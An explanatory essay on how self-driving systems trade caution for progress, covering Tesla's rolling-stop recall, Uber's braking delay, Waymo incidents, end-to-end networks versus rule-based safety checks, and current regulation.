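Assertive driving can be reasonable if engineers specify which safety margins it may reduce. A car can start promptly at a green light without getting closer to a pedestrian. But if it accelerates past someone who has just cleared its bumper, it leaves less room in case they turn back.

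### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla wrote a trade-off into its software openly. In October 2020 it gave some users of Full Self-Driving (Beta) a feature that let the car roll through all-way stops, junctions where every driver must come to a halt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for using it:

- The driver had enabled it in the profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
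- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The car had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Engineers wrote these conditions by hand, and the driver chose whether to use the feature. The car skipped the legally required pause to make the ride smoother and save a few seconds.

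The danger at any one junction was probably small. A car travelling at 5.6 mph stops in about 1.7 m, assuming a response time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. But the rolling-stop feature depended on the car detecting everyone nearby. A full stop gives the software another chance to detect a cyclist it missed, and the feature removed that chance exactly when the software had detected nobody.

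Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. It disabled the rolling-stop feature instead of adding an eighth condition or lowering the speed, and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* confirms that later releases would also leave it out. This is the simplest fix among these cases, because removing the feature removes the need to decide how much weight to give it.

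Many people roll through stop signs. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she does it, but only when it is safe, and that she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo car to judge the risk. A car that learned from drivers like her would learn to roll through stops, but it wouldn't necessarily learn when she chooses to stop fully.

### Who bears the risk of a driving profile?

Tesla's current speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, also let the driver choose how assertive the car is. The faster profiles give up some room and time to react so the car can make quicker progress. The company designs the profiles and the driver picks one, but pedestrians and people in other cars share the risk.

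A driving profile is a sensible way to express taste as long as every option keeps the same minimum distances and obeys the same stop signs. The rolling stop broke that condition by making a legal duty, coming to a full stop, part of the choice of driving style.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving over alleged traffic violations. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* lists running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic among them. NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the Tesla had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable risk.

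These reports don't establish that a trade-off caused the violations. Some owners complained that the software failed to recognise traffic lights correctly, and a car that misreads a red light will run it under any profile. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know what the car had detected and which profile the driver had selected.

In a newer case, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit near schools. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles to decide whether to grant the petition. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the record lists no crashes. The allegation, even if true, doesn't show whether the cars missed the signs or were keeping up with other traffic.

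### How fast is too fast near a school?

Speed is also the issue in a Waymo accident. On 23 January 2026, one of the company's cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a street at drop-off time with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The child ran out from between stopped vehicles. The car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

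With the same response time and braking as before, a car needs about 8 m to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 m from 10 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place. There is no evidence so far that the software traded caution for progress, and a human driver might have hit the child harder. But the speed chosen for that street determines how much room a child has to make a mistake, whether an engineer specifies the speed or the car learns it from other drivers.

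### One second without braking

The clearest fatal example is from March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB found in its 2019 final report that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

Uber's engineers had also programmed the software to hold back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for something harmless. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. A car at 40 mph travels about 18 m in one second, and braking at 7 m/s² for that second would slow it by about 16 mph.

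The delay was a hand-written trade-off to avoid unnecessary braking, and it was one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, since she had been looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's management of safety. The delay made it essential that she was paying attention, but left her almost no time to react. Uber removed it after the crash.

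### What does over-caution cost?

The engineers were right to worry about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause the car behind to hit it, and passengers who experience this often enough will stop using the system. But the engineers mistakenly suppressed braking for real emergencies as well. Better sensors and tracking reduce false alarms while still letting the car brake in an emergency.

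Stopping can also be dangerous or disruptive. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other vehicles because the traffic lights were out, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). If a stopped car blocks an ambulance, the person who needs it may suffer far more than anyone in the car. That is a good reason to have features that keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, and removing those features entirely would have been the wrong fix for the school-bus fault.

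Restrictions can also put passengers at risk in a less visible way. When Waymo stops driving on freeways, some passengers will travel with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are much safer on freeways than human drivers are, those trips become more dangerous, even though driverless cars no longer endanger road workers there.

Waymo's overall figures make this argument hard to dismiss. In December 2025, by which time its cars had covered 100 million driverless miles, Bindley reported the company's figure of 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. But these figures cover all driving and don't show how the cars perform on freeways, so they can't settle whether the freeway ban reduces or increases deaths.

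### Can a safe fleet still break an important rule?

Waymo's cars can crash far less often than human drivers and still pass school buses illegally, because most miles involve no school bus and most illegal passes end without a collision.

By a rough calculation, the 12 cited passes would barely change the fleet's average number of serious crashes. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the fleet drove about 18 million miles during the nine weeks of the faulty release. Suppose human drivers would have had four serious crashes over that distance. A fleet with 91% fewer would average 0.36. If each of the 12 passes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a child, together they would add 0.012 to that average, and the fleet would still have 90.7% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

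The risk to a child getting off a bus depends on how often the cars fail to wait. Waymo's recall filing doesn't give the number of stopped buses its cars met, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it. Twelve failures would be 1% of 1,200 buses but 10% of 120. Miles driven safely on empty streets at night improve the cars' average without reducing the risk to that child.

The comparison with human drivers also leaves out that hundreds of cars can run the same faulty software, while a person who misjudges a road closure makes only one mistake. Five Waymo cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May. A good average can hide a fault like this until the right conditions trigger it many times within hours.

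Counting broken rules reveals such faults sooner than counting crashes. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus problem because the cars were illegally passing buses more often, before anyone was hurt. The crash rate would not have revealed it until a car hit a child. The company's Safety Board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall.

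## Can a driving system trained end to end do without fixed rules?

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor data and produces a path or steering commands. Engineers don't write separate programs to recognise objects, predict traffic and plan a route through it. When the path is wrong in training, the correction passes back through the whole network, including the layers that process the images. Such a system can drive without any written traffic rules. Engineers can still add a separate component that checks each path before the car follows it, but companies disagree about whether this is necessary.

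### The case for learning everything

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued for end-to-end learning in a late 2025 social-media post, which qwagrox quotes in part in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. In one example, a large puddle covers the car's lane, and the driver can see far enough ahead to know that nothing is coming the other way. A person sees at once that it is better to go around. Elluswamy argued that programmers can't easily write such trade-offs down, and that human values are easier to learn from data than to codify.

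Hand-built interfaces between modules also discard information. The perception module might report a pedestrian as a box with a position and a speed, so the planner can't use the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone unless an engineer thought to include it. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy gives the example of animals near the road, which may cross or stay put. An end-to-end network can use anything in the images that helps it predict which they will do.

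Waymo accepts much of this argument. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early systems, which had separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, as unmaintainable at scale. The company now prefers a few large models, so that they learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

Learned systems can also improve without new rules. If a car handles an unusual junction badly, engineers can add similar scenes to the training data, whereas a new rule might conflict with an old one in another situation. Every day, Tesla's cars supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving, from which the company selects the most useful clips.

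Good drivers sometimes break rules. In *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. The company examined 708 samples of European driving in which its system was over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This is good evidence that the car fits in with surrounding traffic, but it doesn't show that the traffic's speed was safe.

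Imitation has a well-known weakness, which qwagrox calls causal confusion. Suppose that in most recordings a driver brakes just after the brake lights ahead come on, because both drivers are approaching a red light. The network may learn to respond to the brake lights and ignore the traffic light. More data corrects this only if it includes enough scenes where one signal appears without the other, such as a red light with no car ahead.

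### The case for a separate check

In Elluswamy's puddle example, the system must decide whether avoiding the water is worth a detour and whether the oncoming lane is clear for long enough. Only the first decision is hard to express as a formula. If the car needs four seconds in the oncoming lane at 50 km/h, and another car could approach at the same speed, the gap between them would shrink by 111 m in that time. A check could permit the detour whenever the sensors show at least that much clear road, plus a margin, and the network would still choose whether to take it.

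A check that always banned crossing the line would block a sensible manoeuvre. A separate layer is therefore much easier to justify for a few measurable limits than for the whole traffic code.

Engineers can read a fixed rule, calculate its effects and test it on a track. If the rule is checked separately from the neural network, they can also adapt it to a region by changing one setting instead of retraining the network. For example, turning right on a red light is legal in most of the US but illegal in New York City unless a sign allows it. Ksenia Se, who interviewed Ali Kani of the chipmaker NVIDIA for the newsletter Turing Post, lists such regional settings among the reasons to keep a rule-based layer, along with the difficulty of auditing a neural network.

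A fixed check also stays the same when the system is retrained. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A separate rule to stay stopped while the bus's stop arm was out would not have depended on those predictions, though the car would still have needed to detect the arm.

The third advantage is that the check and the network may fail at different times. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and the check misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours. But shared failures matter most, as with Weast's two sensing systems. If 1% of the dangerous paths come from an object that neither component detects, one gets through about every 910,000 hours. Making the rules stricter would hardly help, because about 90%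 of the remaining failures come from these undetected objects.

A check can also cause harm by braking unnecessarily. As a network improves, it proposes fewer dangerous paths for the check to catch, while false alarms may stay as common as before. This is the best argument for eventually removing the check. However, the remaining dangerous paths may be the ones engineers are least likely to find in testing. A company would need to measure how often the check catches dangerous paths and how often it brakes unnecessarily before concluding that it does more harm than good.

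### What do the companies build?

Most of these systems are either Level 2, where a person supervises all the time and takes over when necessary, or Level 4, where the car has to reach safety by itself within the places and conditions its developer has approved.

| Company | What the company trains | What checks the path | Can the check override the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (Level 2) | One network, from images to controls | The driver, with emergency braking as a backup | Yes |
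| Waymo (Level 4) | A large model that perceives, predicts and plans | A separate validation layer, itself based on AI | Yes, according to Waymo |
| Mobileye | Networks within separate modules | Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) | Yes, by requiring a safe response |
| NVIDIA (Level 2, with Level 4 planned) | An end-to-end network that proposes a path | A parallel rule-based system | Yes, by blocking the path or taking over |

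Tesla describes the path its system chooses as the result of "continuous probabilistic optimization", which it considers incompatible with rules-based regulation. It lists driver monitoring, context-dependent system limits, driver education and warnings as parts of its safety design, but not a separate check on each path. The company compares how often automatic emergency braking activates with and without its system engaged, so the braking evidently still works as a backup while the network drives. Emergency braking usually acts only when a collision is close, and it would not stop a car from passing a school bus.

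Relying on a human driver makes sense only when the car has one. According to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy said early in the year that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin operate without a safety driver. Evidence about the supervised system therefore can't establish how safe those cars are.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. But "end-to-end" describes how a company trains its network, so a system with that label may still have another component that checks the planned path.

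Waymo also trains its model end to end, but the model produces a list of objects and road features that other software can inspect. A separate layer in the car then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop", which suggests a fixed rule, but also describes it as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning. The layer may always be able to reject a path, but how it determines which paths to reject is partly learned.

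The layer may not be fully independent either. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the part of the model that generates paths also supplies signals for validating them. If that part misses a row of cones, the validation layer could receive the same error. Neither post explains how often the layer rejects a path or what the car does next. Waymo's cars were still driving into closed freeway lanes two months after the 2026 post, so either the layer missed the closures or its rules didn't cover them.

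Mobileye combines learned and hand-built parts. A 2025 forum post, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"*, quotes the company's description of a "compound AI system" that includes end-to-end perception. According to the post, Mobileye kept its separate modules and rewrote some of them as neural networks, so engineers can insert restrictions such as RSS between the modules.

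NVIDIA sells its driving software to carmakers, starting with the Mercedes-Benz CLA. It describes an end-to-end system for the main driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" as a guardrail. According to an NVIDIA product page, the safety stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning. This could make it more independent than Waymo's layer, although one dirty camera can still impair both of NVIDIA's systems.

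The company's executives describe two ways for the rule-based system to intervene. Kani told Se that it can block a right turn on red that the network considers physically possible. In TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, instead describes an evaluator that switches control to the simpler system when confidence is low. Only the block could help when the network is confident and wrong. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its launch announcement how the car settles a disagreement between the two systems.

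In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA promises "independent safety checks" on its Alpamayo driving model but does not describe them, so the claim is too vague to assess. Se also reports that NVIDIA warns the open version of Alpamayo is not a complete driving system and lacks redundant safety mechanisms. Tests of that model alone are therefore a poor guide to how a finished car behaves.

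### Testing a network with and without a check

In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recorded drive and compare the network's planned path with what the human driver did. The car returns to the recorded position at every step, so mistakes can't add up. A network that steers 5 cm too far left each second would look nearly perfect. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the network's plan, so the same error would put it a metre off course after 20 seconds.

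Other traffic in the simulation should also react to the car. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, a replayed vehicle behind may drive into it, so engineers learn little about what a real driver would do. Waymo therefore simulates traffic that responds to its car. For each run, engineers can count collisions, measure progress along the route and record hard braking or sharp turns as signs of discomfort.

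The two kinds of test can rank planners very differently. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found that the best open-loop results came from a network that received the centre line of the lane but no information about other vehicles, so it could avoid a crash only by luck. In closed-loop tests, a simple rule-based planner beat the learned ones. The result still shows that an open-loop score is weak evidence of safety. It no longer shows that rule-based planners drive better, because networks have improved since then, and self-play policies such as Gigaflow now drive very long distances in simulation between incidents.

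*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tests the check directly by adding a rule-based layer to a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The layer checked whether each path was physically possible and avoided collisions, and it reduced collisions by 95% compared with the planner alone. The researchers also drove the combined system in central San Francisco. This is strong evidence that a simple check helps a network with limited training, but a network trained on far more driving would leave fewer collisions to prevent.

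The effect on progress varies more. Bouton and colleagues' shield slowed the turn whenever another car was present, whereas the filter in *VLSA* helped a robot arm finish more tasks overall. A check has little downside when the machine has a good alternative to the rejected path. If the machine can only stop, the downside depends on where it stops.

Closed-loop results are also only as reliable as the simulator. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, recommend rerunning a real drive in simulation with the same software and sensor data and measuring how much the result differs from what happened. They point out that open-loop replay is enough for some questions. To find out how often emergency braking activates needlessly, engineers can replay ordinary drives and count the activations, which takes far fewer resources than closed-loop simulation.

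Road records don't yet show whether the check is necessary. Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with its supervised system than in manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. But people choose when to use the system, and Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Waymo's cars have a low rate of serious crashes, but they have lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as a validation layer, so that layer may account for much or little of their advantage over human drivers.

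A company could measure the layer's contribution by recording every path it rejects on the road, then simulating each scene with the layer switched off. Engineers would count the crashes it prevented and the times it stopped the car needlessly. If the company published both numbers, regulators would learn much more from them than from the phrase "hard backstop".

### What does the law require?

Lawmakers can prescribe particular behaviour, set an overall level of safety, or ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Current rules use all three approaches.

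| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | A safety case and a safety management system |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Law since May 2024; consultation on the draft safety principles closed in September 2026 | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers |
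| US federal rules | Existing standards in force, with changes under way | Fixed equipment standards, crash reports and recalls |
| UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance | In force | Detailed limits on what the system may do |

On 24 June, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation allowing fully autonomous vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and countries have six months to object before it can take effect. A parallel global technical regulation, which countries are meant to write into their own law, requires simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not set a single performance threshold.

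A safety-case approach leaves developers free to choose the design, but a separate check can make the case much easier to prove. Topan and colleagues explain that to show with 95% confidence that a system meets a target failure rate, developers must run it without failure for about three times the target time between failures. For a target of one failure in 10 million hours, an end-to-end system tested as a whole would need 30 million hours. A thousand cars driving 20 hours a day would take about four years to reach that total, and developers might have to repeat the test for a new version of the network.

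With the check from the earlier example, engineers could test the two parts separately. They would need roughly 30,000 hours to show that the network rarely proposes a dangerous path. To show that the check rarely misses one, they would need 3,000 dangerous paths, which they could create in simulation. The hardest part of the argument would be proving that the two don't fail together.

A good safety case needs more than an average failure rate. Topan and colleagues give the example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall, but whose crashes mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Regulators could reasonably refuse to approve it because it would shift the danger onto road workers.

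Britain sets an overall standard. The government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says officials will use safety principles to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* counts ten draft principles. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* says they draw on five kinds of behaviour, including anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Careful and competent drivers sometimes cross a line to pass a broken-down van, so the standard leaves room for judgement that a strict reading of the traffic code would not. It doesn't specify whether that judgement should come from a network or a written rule.

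Regulation 171, which covers systems that a driver supervises, is much more specific. For example, it limits sideways acceleration and restricts manoeuvres that the system starts on its own. Tesla asked for exemptions from these limits and from the speed restriction under an EU procedure for new technology. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised system on 10 April 2026 (The Next Web, *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised*, 2026).

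In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW describes more than 1,000 of its own test runs and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. It also increased mandatory reporting from yearly to monthly. Nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". Even with no incidents, the true rate could be as high as one in 8 million kilometres, and drivers were supervising throughout. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council asks RDW to publish the evidence that the system improves safety beyond the crash-avoidance features already mandatory in the EU. The request is fair, because those features may provide much of a driver's protection.

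US federal standards cover equipment in detail but driving only slightly. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announces a proposal to stop requiring a brake pedal in vehicles that only a computer can drive. The automatic emergency braking standard that NHTSA finalised in 2024 comes closer to regulating behaviour, because it includes tests of whether a light vehicle brakes in time for a pedestrian. It sets a minimum for emergencies and doesn't cover everyday decisions, such as how fast to drive past a school. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation listed eight sets of changes covering ten vehicle standards, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Several bills to create a national framework were before Congress in June (Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*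 (2026)).

States set most traffic law, including the duty to stop for a school bus. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates possible defects and orders recalls when it finds one. It still requires companies to report certain crashes (AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*). A company can therefore release an end-to-end system without first showing federal regulators that it will stop for a school bus. If the system doesn't, NHTSA may learn of the fault only after cars have passed stopped buses.
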